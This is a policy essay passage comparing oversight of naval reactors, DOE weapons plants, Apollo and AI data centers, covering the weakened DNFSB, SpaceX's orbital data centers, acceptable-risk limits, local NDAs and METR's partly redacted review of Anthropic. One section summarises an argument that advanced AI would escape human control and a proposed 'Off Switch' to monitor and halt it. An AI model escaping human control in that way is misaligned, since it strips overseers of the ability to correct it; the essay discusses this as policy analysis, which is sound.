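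Rickover's long tenure is a better explanation, provided it isn't reduced to his personality. He ran the programme for over thirty years, interviewed officers himself and expected his own engineers to question every contractor's work. The DOE, by contrast, was on its fifth secretary by 1985, less than eight years after it opened. Since Rickover retired, his successors have served eight-year terms, which Congress later wrote into law. The programme's record has stayed good for more than four decades since he left, so it can't have depended on him alone. A director who stays for eight years is likely to face the results of his own decisions, and has time to build a staff that can tell when a contractor is wrong.

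General Electric's history supports this. The company ran Hanford from 1946 until the mid-1960s, including on the night of the iodine release. In the same years it ran a laboratory in New York State that designed reactors for Rickover. The two jobs were different, but the company and the government were the same. Rickover's office could check the company's work in detail, while the AEC's production managers largely left safety to the contractor.

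Foreign governments can refuse entry to nuclear-powered ships, as New Zealand has by law since 1987. This gives the Navy an outside check that the weapons plants never had, since neighbours of a plant like Hanford had no such power. When the Navy found in 2008 that the submarine USS *Houston* had been leaking tiny amounts of radioactivity, it told Japan, where the submarine had docked. The threat of refusal probably encourages that kind of openness. But Rickover had set his standards before foreign visits became common, so the need for port access more likely helped maintain the standards than created them. New Zealand's ban also had more to do with opposition to nuclear weapons than with any reactor's record.

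Part of the difference comes from the work itself. A naval reactor keeps its fuel sealed for years, while the weapons plants had to dissolve theirs. The Navy's used fuel went to a DOE plant in Idaho, which dissolved it to recover the uranium until 1992. The DOE is still treating the waste from that work, which the Navy's clean record leaves out.

The government tried the Navy's approach on the weapons plants in 1989, when James Watkins, a retired admiral who had served under Rickover, became energy secretary. His inspection teams documented thousands of problems at the sites. Watkins could make managers report problems but could not quickly make the old plants safe, and none of the Savannah River reactors returned to regular production.

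### A safety board that can only advise

Congress wanted a more permanent remedy, and during 1987 its members considered putting the weapons plants under the NRC or creating a new body with power to shut them down. Supporters of a strong regulator warned against creating another "toothless tiger". Their concern had precedent, since the AEC had ignored its advisers on the N Reactor's dome.

Opponents of NRC oversight worried that delays and costs imposed for safety could amount to "unilateral disarmament". The NRC did not want the job either, citing its limited resources and lack of experience with weapons. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) instead. Its five seats are for nuclear safety experts appointed by the president with the Senate's approval. The Board can inspect plants, demand reports and issue subpoenas, but it can't impose fines or close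 facilities.

This debate is some of the clearest evidence that a security justification can change who oversees a project. Lawmakers agreed that the DOE needed an outside check, but they withheld regulatory powers largely because the plants made weapons. Opponents of full regulation gave this reason openly.

The Board has influence because the DOE must answer it in public. When the Board issues a formal recommendation, the energy secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it. A secretary who accepts must produce a plan, and one who rejects must give reasons. The Board can then repeat its advice, and the secretary has to report the final decision to Congress. If the danger is immediate or severe, the Board also sends its advice to the president.

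In 2009, for instance, the Board warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium plant in New Mexico could expose the public to more than 100 times the DOE's guideline dose. The energy secretary accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material, moved plutonium into stronger containers and began to strengthen the building. The Board could not order these changes, but a secretary who rejected the recommendation would have had to defend that choice to Congress, and would have faced much more blame if an earthquake had followed.

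According to Offenhauer, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first twenty years. This record may overstate the Board's power, because the Board may have avoided recommendations that it expected a secretary to refuse. An accepted recommendation can also lead to little action. In 2026 the DOE still had not completed work it had promised in response to a recommendation from 2020.

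### The case against a full regulator

In the 1990s the government considered replacing this arrangement with a full regulator. An advisory committee told the energy secretary in 1995 that outside bodies should regulate nearly all safety at the DOE's nuclear sites. The Board objected, telling Congress in 1998 that licensing the DOE's weapons plants would cost a great deal, add little safety and could interfere with national security.

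Some of the arguments for an adviser instead of a regulator were persuasive. Pantex handles explosives and plutonium together, which no commercial plant does. Many of the buildings predated modern standards, so a regulator would have had to close them or grant many exemptions. An adviser can also raise a concern early, before it can prove that anyone has broken a rule, and engineers may talk more freely to someone who can't fine them.

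Supporters of regulation could reply that the NRC already licensed secret defence work. Private plants in Tennessee and Virginia make highly enriched uranium fuel for the Navy under NRC licences, and the Navy has not run out of fuel. Nuclear weapons are harder to regulate than fuel, but storage tanks and chemical plants are not so different from fuel plants. The Board also had a stake in the debate, because the NRC might have replaced it. The Board's success depended on energy secretaries being willing to listen, while a regulator can withhold a licence from a secretary who isn't. The DOE dropped the idea of NRC regulation by the end of the decade.

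### The Board in 2026

The Board now has one member. The American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* reports that the Board lost its quorum, the minimum number of members for formal decisions, when its chair retired on January 31, 2025. Another member left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee. Without a quorum, the Board can't issue formal recommendations, its main tool. It can still demand reports, because the members delegated that power before they left.

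The Department of Energy (DOE) has been slow to respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). In an April letter to the energy secretary, the DNFSB (2026) listed seven overdue responses and a dozen requests by its staff that the DOE had not met in full. One request concerned electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send a stray current into a bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE that makes the weapons, took part in two meetings about the testers, but on March 11 it paused its help while it considered whether the Board had the right to review them.

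The DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that its difficulties with access were "the most significant in its history". The DOE had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, including requests for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, and for schedules of hazardous experiments at the government's nuclear site in Nevada.

Some DOE officials said they need not answer while the Board lacks a quorum. The NNSA also said that some documents were unfinished advice and that others covered buildings outside the Board's authority. It has a point about the buildings, since the Board oversees only defence nuclear facilities and some of the meetings also dealt with ordinary ones. But the law requires the secretary to give access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", and allows a refusal only when a person lacks a security clearance or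 does not need the information for their duties. The Board's lawyers argue that the DOE therefore can't decide for itself what the Board may see. Congress responded to a similar 2018 dispute between the two by strengthening the Board's right of access.

Neighbours have also lost a source of information. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* says the Board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the DOE on a review of sensitive material. The access dispute was still in the news in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the missing records from Nevada.

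Meanwhile, the weapons plants are getting busier. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report on staff cuts at the NNSA by the GAO, Congress's auditor, describes the agency's workload as its largest since the Cold War. In August the DOE also revised 46 directives and cancelled four. A November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the changes had weakened safety. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) argues that the department is reversing the reforms that followed the Cold War.

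Nobody has shown that the lost access has caused an accident, and the Board reported some "productive engagements" with the DOE in April. The security claim is also not the only cause of the Board's weakness, since it had two empty seats under President Biden, when the DOE was more cooperative. But its troubles support the old argument for a full regulator, which could withhold a licence until it received the documents it needed, while the Board has to ask again and tell Congress. Stronger legal powers would not have fully protected the Board from politics, as Trump's firing of an NRC commissioner in 2025 showed.

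Lee's term ends in October 2027. Unless the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, the Board could then have none.

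## The civilizational justification

Congress limited outside oversight of weapons plants largely because they made weapons. Leaders of AI companies often say their data centers will help humanity, but no American law gives a project special status for that reason.

In February 2026, Elon Musk merged his AI company xAI with his rocket company SpaceX. He wants to run AI data centers on up to a million satellites, and Fortune (2026) quotes him saying the companies' mission is to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". He also made a more practical case in a memo quoted by Scientific American, pointing out that data centers on the ground need immense amounts of power and cooling, and saying he expected orbit to become the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years.

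Sam Altman's version is more practical. In September 2025 he wrote that with 10,000 MW of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. That much power is slightly more than the combined capacity planned for the seven Stargate sites.

National prestige, the reputation a country gains from an impressive achievement, can sound much like a civilizational justification. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the reason would still hold if another country succeeded first. Altman's reason would, since a cancer cure from a Chinese data center would still save American patients, but a promise to keep America ahead would not. Some supporters reply that it matters who builds advanced AI, because a reckless government could misuse it. That may be true, but then somebody has to check that the builder they prefer is more careful.

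Set out in full, the civilizational argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could bring enormous benefits to humanity or save it from disaster.
2. This project makes such an outcome more likely, or brings it sooner.
3. Even a small chance of helping billions of people outweighs a serious risk to the people nearby.
4. The people who build AI understand these chances best.
5. Regulators should therefore accept more local risk and let the builders judge how much is acceptable.

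Without legal status, the argument can affect oversight only by changing how officials weigh costs (premise 3) or whom they trust to decide (premise 4). Most permits leave little room for either. For example, an inspector measuring a generator's exhaust has no reason to consider whether the computers it powers will cure cancer. One exception is in areas where the air already fails federal standards, where the Clean Air Act requires the builder of a major new source of pollution to show that the project's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs. A developer could try to count a cancer cure among those benefits, although the law provides no method for valuing one.

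### A million satellites and a radio licence

SpaceX presented its civilizational justification to an ordinary regulator, the FCC, which is the federal agency that assigns radio frequencies. In February the FCC (2026) asked for public comment on the satellites, and its notice quotes SpaceX's description of them as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". On the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a Type II civilization uses all the energy its star gives off.

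It would be a very small step. If each satellite produced 100 kilowatts, a million of them would produce 100,000 megawatts. The Sun gives off nearly four million billion times as much.

In its March response to objections, SpaceX (2026) began with the "surging demand for AI computing capacity" and promised less environmental harm than ground-based data centers cause. Regulators can use these reasons more easily because they are checkable.

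The FCC approved the plan on November 25. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch at least one satellite by November 2033, a tenth by 2035 and the rest by 2040. The FCC normally sets such deadlines so that companies can't hold on to frequencies that others want. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, gave a national reason for the satellites, saying they would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". Musk replied that they would be a great asset to "America and the world".

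The civilizational claim gave SpaceX no obvious legal advantage, though it may have impressed individual officials. Placing the data centers in orbit did far more to reduce oversight, because a satellite needs no county zoning approval and its solar panels need no air permit. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes the plan as a way to avoid the physical and regulatory limits on ground-based data centers.

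The FCC also ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space safety, had asked for a review of how so many satellites would affect the atmosphere as they burned up. The American Astronomical Society complained that no other licensing agency could consider the harm to telescopes. This gap in oversight would exist whatever reason SpaceX gave for wanting a million satellites.

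### Weighing the neighbours against humanity

Suppose a data center exposes each of 100,000 neighbors to a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year, a risk probably far higher than that of any real data center. On average, ten of them would die each year, or 300 over 30 years. Its developer claims that the AI trained there will cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. The claimed benefit is more than 250 times the local harm.

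But nobody can measure a change of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of extinction, or even tell whether a given data center raises or lowers that risk. If it raises the risk, the same argument leads to the opposite conclusion.

| Assumed effect on extinction risk | Expected effect worldwide | Expected deaths nearby over 30 years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut of 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 lives saved | 300 | 79,700 lives saved |
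| None | None | 300 | 300 lives lost |
| Rise of 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 lives lost | 300 | 80,300 lives lost |

A regulator might accept the size of the effect but be unsure whether the site would raise or lower the risk. On average, approving it would save lives if she were 50.2% confident that it lowers the risk, but would cause more deaths than it prevented if she were only 50.1% confident. Nobody can judge such a question to a tenth of a percentage point. If she thought the site slightly more likely to raise the risk, then by the same arithmetic she should refuse it, even if the neighbours faced no danger.

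The arithmetic is also a strong reason to check the AI. Suppose the two directions are equally likely and a review could establish for certain which is right. The regulator would then approve the site only if the site would help, so the review would be worth nearly 40,000 lives on average. No real review could settle the question completely, but even one that modestly improved her knowledge would be worth a long wait.

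A small probability can justify public spending when evidence supports the estimate. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact by counting asteroids and craters, and governments reasonably pay to track the asteroids. A developer's estimate is not based on any such count, and the developer gains if people believe it.

Some company leaders, including Dario Amodei, accept that the risk from AI is large. They can defend building AI only by arguing that the world is safer with their company in the race than without it. This could be true, since a careful company might discover safety methods that others copy, but the company might also make its rivals hurry. The argument is very hard to test because nobody can observe the world in which the company stayed out.

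Even a correct claim about extinction would excuse fewer local harms than it seems to. Suppose a filter would halve the risk to neighbours, saving 150 lives over 30 years, and the data center could train the same AI with or without it. If fitting the filter causes no delay, the claim about extinction is irrelevant to whether it should be fitted. If fitting it takes a month, the developer would have to show that a month's delay would lose at least 150 of the 80,000 lives, or about 0.2%. That could be true, but it is a much more specific claim than that AI will save humanity.

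### Apollo's reasons and the 1967 fire

Glickman and colleagues complain that supporters of the AI companies treat restraint like blocking the Apollo program. Apollo is a useful comparison, but partly because it shows how restraint can help a project people admire.

President Kennedy gave a civilizational reason for Apollo in public. At Rice University in September 1962, he said the knowledge gained in space must serve "the progress of all people". He had also told Congress in 1961 that space was part of a contest between freedom and tyranny. In private he cared mostly about the contest. Eight days after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in April 1961, he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

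In November 1962 a hidden recorder taped Kennedy telling NASA's administrator, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space". He added that only beating the Soviets could justify spending so much so quickly. The reason he gave Webb was prestige, since coming second would have produced the same moon rocks. His views may have softened by September 1963, when he suggested to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together.

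Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and by 1967 NASA was short of time. On January 27 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown in a capsule on the launch pad. NASA had filled it with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. Faulty wiring probably started a fire. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket beneath them held no fuel, so the rescue crews were poorly prepared.

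NASA investigated itself, through a review board on which six of the eight members worked for the agency. The board still published a harsh report within about ten weeks, criticising the capsule's design, wiring and workmanship.

Congress then learned of an earlier warning. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, had reviewed the work of North American Aviation, the company that built the capsule, and written that he could not find "a substantive basis for confidence in future performance". NASA never showed his review to Congress. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, agency officials said they knew of no such report, and Webb later resisted releasing it. A congressman published a copy that April. The Senate's space committee concluded in 1968 that the problems Phillips had found did not cause the fire, but that NASA should have told Congress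 about them.

In August 1967 Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans and warn its administrator about hazards. At most four of its nine members could be NASA employees. Like the board that Congress later created for the weapons plants, the panel could only advise. After the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the commission that investigated found that the panel's work had not been specific or timely enough.

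Talk of human progress is hard to blame for the 1967 fire. The deadline came from the race with the Soviets, and NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier capsules without a fire, which probably made its engineers complacent. NASA also withheld the Phillips review partly to protect its dealings with a contractor, a reason any commercial customer might give. But Apollo is good evidence against premise 4, because NASA's engineers knew more about spacecraft than anyone in Congress and still overlooked a danger that seemed obvious afterwards.

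Apollo also recovered quickly after outsiders examined it. NASA replaced the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. The next crew flew 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire, and NASA still met Kennedy's deadline. Civilian control helped, since senators could question NASA in public, while the people downwind of Hanford waited 37 years to hear about the iodine release.

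Grissom once said that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life". As an experienced test pilot, he could accept that risk for himself, whereas people who already live beside a proposed data center have not chosen to accept its risks.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also challenge Premise 4 in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that engineers in dangerous industries normally start from a limit on risk that society has accepted for a particular use. Because governments have set no such limits for AI, companies and AI safety organisations have set their own, which they defend by pointing to a race with China and the risk of extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers are, in effect, deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

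Khlaaf and Myers West base their evidence partly on how companies use the term "safety case". In ordinary engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system meets a limit already set. A top-rated emergency shutdown system, for example, may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. They found that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used a safety case to help set the limit. Other proposals included promises that a model would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but did not define how many deaths that meant or how unlikely it had to be.

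The paper contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and leave the public's representatives to decide whether to accept it. He did not oppose the arms race, which makes his view good evidence for the paper's argument.

In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed that no plant should expose a person to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also proposed that designers aim for 1 in 100 million, which leaves a wide margin in case their calculations are wrong. The paper's abstract also gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times as high, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat the mismatch in a footnote. Solomon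 and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, list Starr's target as 1 in 100 million, so that is probably what he meant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its own goal in 1986, after several years of public comment. The goal covers sudden deaths from reactor accidents among people living near a plant.

| Limit | Yearly chance of death for one person | Expected deaths among 100,000 people |
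|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 10 a year |
| NRC goal | About 1 in 2 million | 1 every 20 years |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million | 1 every 1,000 years |

The imaginary data center would just meet Starr's upper limit, but its risk would be about 200 times the NRC's goal. Solomon and Nelson thought a gap as wide as the one between Starr's two numbers might hide any benefit of having a number. They compared about 90 proposed safety criteria for nuclear power and found little agreement, even among proposals with equally plausible reasons. They called the choice of a limit "highly subjective".

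That finding supports Starr's view that expertise can't settle how much risk is acceptable. It also makes the history of nuclear limits look less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, because many of the proposals came from industry and its experts. Starr himself had founded a research institute funded by electricity companies. But a public regulator then made the choice, and people could object before it did.

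Starr also proposed a remedy for the unequal sharing of risks and benefits. Since the danger falls mainly on people near a plant, he wanted the operator to give them benefits and count these as an operating cost. Solomon and Nelson mention a credit on local electricity bills. A developer who expects a project to help all 8 billion people could do the same for the few thousand who live near the site.

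Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses of AI, and their argument applies much better to system safety than to site safety. Federal and state laws already limit a gas turbine's emissions, regardless of what its owner believes about extinction. It is also unclear whether talk of extinction caused the gap they describe. Companies would have to set their own limits wherever governments had set none, and governments may have chosen not to set them for commercial reasons.

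Some of their other points are weaker. They call extinction "speculative" and argue that the neural networks behind AI can't solve problems outside their training data. Models have since become far more capable, so this supposed limitation is no longer a good reason to dismiss the danger. Their preferred method, testing a system for one use, doesn't easily cover a general-purpose model that people use for millions of tasks.

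### Using the same stakes to ask for stricter control

Many people who fear extinction want much stricter oversight, and some AI company leaders have backed laws to slow development. Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since 2000. They expect AI much more capable than people to escape human control by default and probably cause human extinction, because developers have "no robust means to steer and control" it.

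Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI work everywhere and stop it. Governments would then use it to halt the most advanced development until researchers had good reason to think it safe, which could take decades. Large data centers would be central to this plan because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders can already track a site the size of New Carlisle from satellite images.

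This argument reaches the opposite conclusion to the civilizational one. Barnett and Scher accept that the fate of humanity outweighs almost anything else, but they reject premise 2 because they think most ways of continuing to build AI make disaster more likely. They also reject premise 4. Khlaaf and Myers West consider the danger of extinction speculative, while Barnett and Scher consider it the likely result of continuing to build AI, but neither pair would let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

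The case for the Off Switch has the same measurement problem as the developer's claim. Barnett and Scher's forecast of extinction can't be checked against past cases, and a long halt would delay any cures that AI might find. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan would slow the benefits of AI and be difficult to carry out. They also see a medium risk that it would leave the world stuck with bad values or a lasting authoritarian government, since whoever controlled the Off Switch would have great power.

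## What may be kept secret, and what secrecy does to safety

Satellite images can show outsiders how large a data center is, but not what its developer promised the county or what the models inside can do. Companies and governments have four main ways to keep such things secret.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as a cheaper way to train a model. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal certain information, and data center developers often ask local officials to sign one. Classification is an official's decision that releasing information would damage national security. Under the Atomic Energy Act, though, information about designing nuclear weapons or making material for them is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out alone. The law calls this Restricted Data, and lawyers call it "born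 secret".

| Kind | Who imposes it | Who is shut out | How long it lasts | Can a safety inspector get in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The company that owns the information | Competitors and the public | As long as the company keeps it secret | Usually, but must keep it confidential |
| NDA with local officials | The developer, by contract | Residents, and sometimes other local bodies | Often years | Yes, if the inspector knows about the project |
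| Classification | Officials using the president's authority | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know | Usually 10 to 25 years, sometimes longer | Only with a clearance and a need to know |
| Restricted Data | Congress, through the Atomic Energy Act | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know | Until the government declassifies it | Only with a clearance and a need to know |

Trade secrets give a company little protection from inspectors. Federal workplace inspectors may examine a secret process, but they commit a crime if they disclose what they learn. The Clean Air Act also gives the public access to emissions data, even when a company considers the data a trade secret. People near New Carlisle can therefore find out what the generators emit, though Amazon can keep its chip designs secret.

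The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment. Outsiders can hardly enforce that rule, because they would first have to know the secret. People downwind of Hanford, for example, had never heard of the iodine release. Officials can also keep information quiet without classifying it, as the DOE did with its rewritten reactor rules.

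### Secrecy agreements with local officials

Virginia has the most complete count of data center NDAs. The sociologist Eric Bonds and his student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of 31 had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Bonds thinks the true number is higher, because some localities may not treat an NDA as a public record.

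*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. Local officials had signed NDAs for most of them. Some agreements last for years, and many require officials to warn the company before releasing records so that it has time to object. The Minnesota Star Tribune counted eight cities and two counties with NDAs in that state and reported that North Mankato agreed to one five minutes after a developer asked by email.

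The results from Pennsylvania are more mixed. In *‘Out of the conversation’*, Turner (2026) found NDAs at four of the nine data center projects in the governor's fast-track permitting programme, while nearly all the other municipalities he asked said they had none. NDAs were therefore more common among the projects the state most wanted to hurry, but the state's favour may not have caused the secrecy. Amazon was behind several of the fast-track projects, and a large company might ask for both fast-tracking and NDAs. One Pennsylvania expert on public records told Turner that the agreements aren't legally enforceable, but officials who think they are bound will probably keep quiet anyway.

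An NDA can keep information from other officials as well as residents. Pima County, Arizona, signed one for an Amazon proposal called Project Blue. The city of Tucson would have supplied the water and power, but its leaders said they knew little about the plan until late. One county supervisor, Matt Heinz, said he didn't know the agreement covered him until a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it. Tucson's council rejected the project, and the county decided that its NDAs must end 90 days before any vote.

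In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, the secrecy extended to a study of the site's environmental effects. At a town hall in June 2026, local officials and the developer, Applied Digital, said the study had found negligible effects, then admitted that they would not release it, and residents booed. The study may well be right, but nobody at the meeting could check its assumptions about water.

Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gives securities law as his main reason for using NDAs, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). News of a planned site could move the company's share price, and an official who didn't know the rules might break insider trading law. That is a good reason for silence before a project is announced, but the state had announced this one in May, so it does little to explain why the study was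 still secret in June. In nearby West Feliciana Parish, officials signed no NDA for a $10 billion data center and posted the water and power agreements online.

Developers also have a reason for secrecy unrelated to safety, which is the price of land. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* quotes a Visa executive who says the price rises steeply once the seller knows who wants the land. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, offers a better defence, that companies tell officials more if the officials promise to keep it quiet. An official who sees a water plan early can object to it early, but may not be free to show it to the farmers who use the same aquifer.

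TJ Ciccone, an Oracle executive, says almost every new data center later goes through a public process that reveals the relevant facts. State inspectors can also demand emissions data even if a county has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Such an agreement therefore mainly delays when neighbours learn the facts. The delay harms them most where few permits are still required, as with the data centers that no longer need a wetlands permit. In Farmington, Minnesota, planning had gone on for six months before residents knew the project was a data center, according to an environmental group.

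Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. At a hearing in Ohio, Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have tried to ban the agreements, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a measure on data center transparency (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). A Wisconsin bill would ban NDAs but keep the protection for trade secrets (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026, *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials*). Under that approach, a company could hide the design of its cooling system but not how much water it uses. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs at four of the state's seven major projects and secrecy without NDAs at the other three, so a ban might achieve less than its sponsors hope.

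### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

County NDAs mainly affect site safety, while AI companies hold the secrets that matter most for system safety. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find dangerous behaviour in each new model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

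METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can see the conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

That reason is both commercial and about safety, because a faster way to train models is worth money to a rival and might also bring dangerous models sooner. Since the evidence is hidden, outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

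METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second group of experts can't see that evidence, though their review would be especially useful where the interpretation is unclear.

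Even so, METR's access revealed something the public could not have learned alone. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions of the report can be true, but a reader of the public one would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its speed than the company believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

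The companies invited METR in, and one that dislikes its findings can refuse to let it back. METR also has to keep secrets to retain the companies' trust. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, under which only the researchers directly involved may know about some unreleased models. Reports can still avoid heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out nothing important to its conclusions without saying so.

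### Why secrecy might harm safety or protect it

People who want more openness point out that reviewers miss things. Suppose each reviewer of a design has a 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw. Five reviewers working independently would catch it about 41% of the time, and 50 would catch it more than 99% of the time. Secrecy limits the number of reviewers. It also makes warnings easier to ignore, as when the AEC withheld its experts' doubts about the Fermi reactor.

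Defenders of secrecy reply that a larger audience also contains more people who might do harm. Suppose one in a million readers of a recipe for a deadly virus is willing and able to make it. If 50 people read it, the chance that at least one will make the virus is 1 in 20,000. If 100,000 people read it, the chance is nearly 10%.

With these numbers, a government should let in only about 50 reviewers. More readers would add almost nothing to the chance of finding the flaw, while the danger of misuse would keep growing. But real reviewers aren't independent. Fifty people with the same employer and training may overlook the same flaw, so a few outsiders could help more than dozens of extra insiders.

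The calculation also applies only to knowledge that would help an attacker. If spores are drifting towards a street, the people who live there need to know, and warning them doesn't teach anyone how to grow spores.

Physicists kept results secret before any government ordered them to. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that in 1940 scientists influenced by Leo Szilard withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy may have slowed the German programme, although some historians think Germany also rejected graphite because of its cost.

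Later secrecy worked less well. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, shows how far scholars disagree about what this means for AI. Katja Grace judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord expected the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos, which would leave the leading team little extra time for safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe worried more that secrecy damages an organisation's own deliberations. The disagreement is partly about how long a secret has to last to be useful. A delay of a few years could help a great deal, but only if researchers used it for safety work.

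### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Deciding what to keep secret is harder in biological research because the same experiment can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthrax bacteria form spores that can kill people who inhale them, though antibiotics often work if doctors give them early. On April 2, 1979, spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. According to a second-hand account by Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it before the next shift started the machines.

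The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Doctors in the city did not know what they were treating, and it took about eight days for a pathologist to identify anthrax. Officials then handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people despite the cover story, but they warned residents about their food when the danger had come through the air. The KGB took the hospital records, and two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes to preserve some evidence.

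President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, a capable scientist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then took a team to the city and learned only there that he had been wrong. The team mapped where the victims had been on April 2 and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

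Secrecy probably led to more deaths in the first week, because doctors could have prescribed antibiotics sooner if they had known about the leak, though it was not the reason the filter had been removed. The fear of spreading dangerous knowledge can't justify the cover story, because news of a laboratory leak would not have helped anyone make a weapon. It would have shown that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. That treaty provided for no inspectors, so neither the public nor any foreign expert had a right to look inside the laboratory.

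### The anthrax letters and the new laboratories

The 2001 anthrax letters are better evidence that people can use dangerous knowledge to kill. That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

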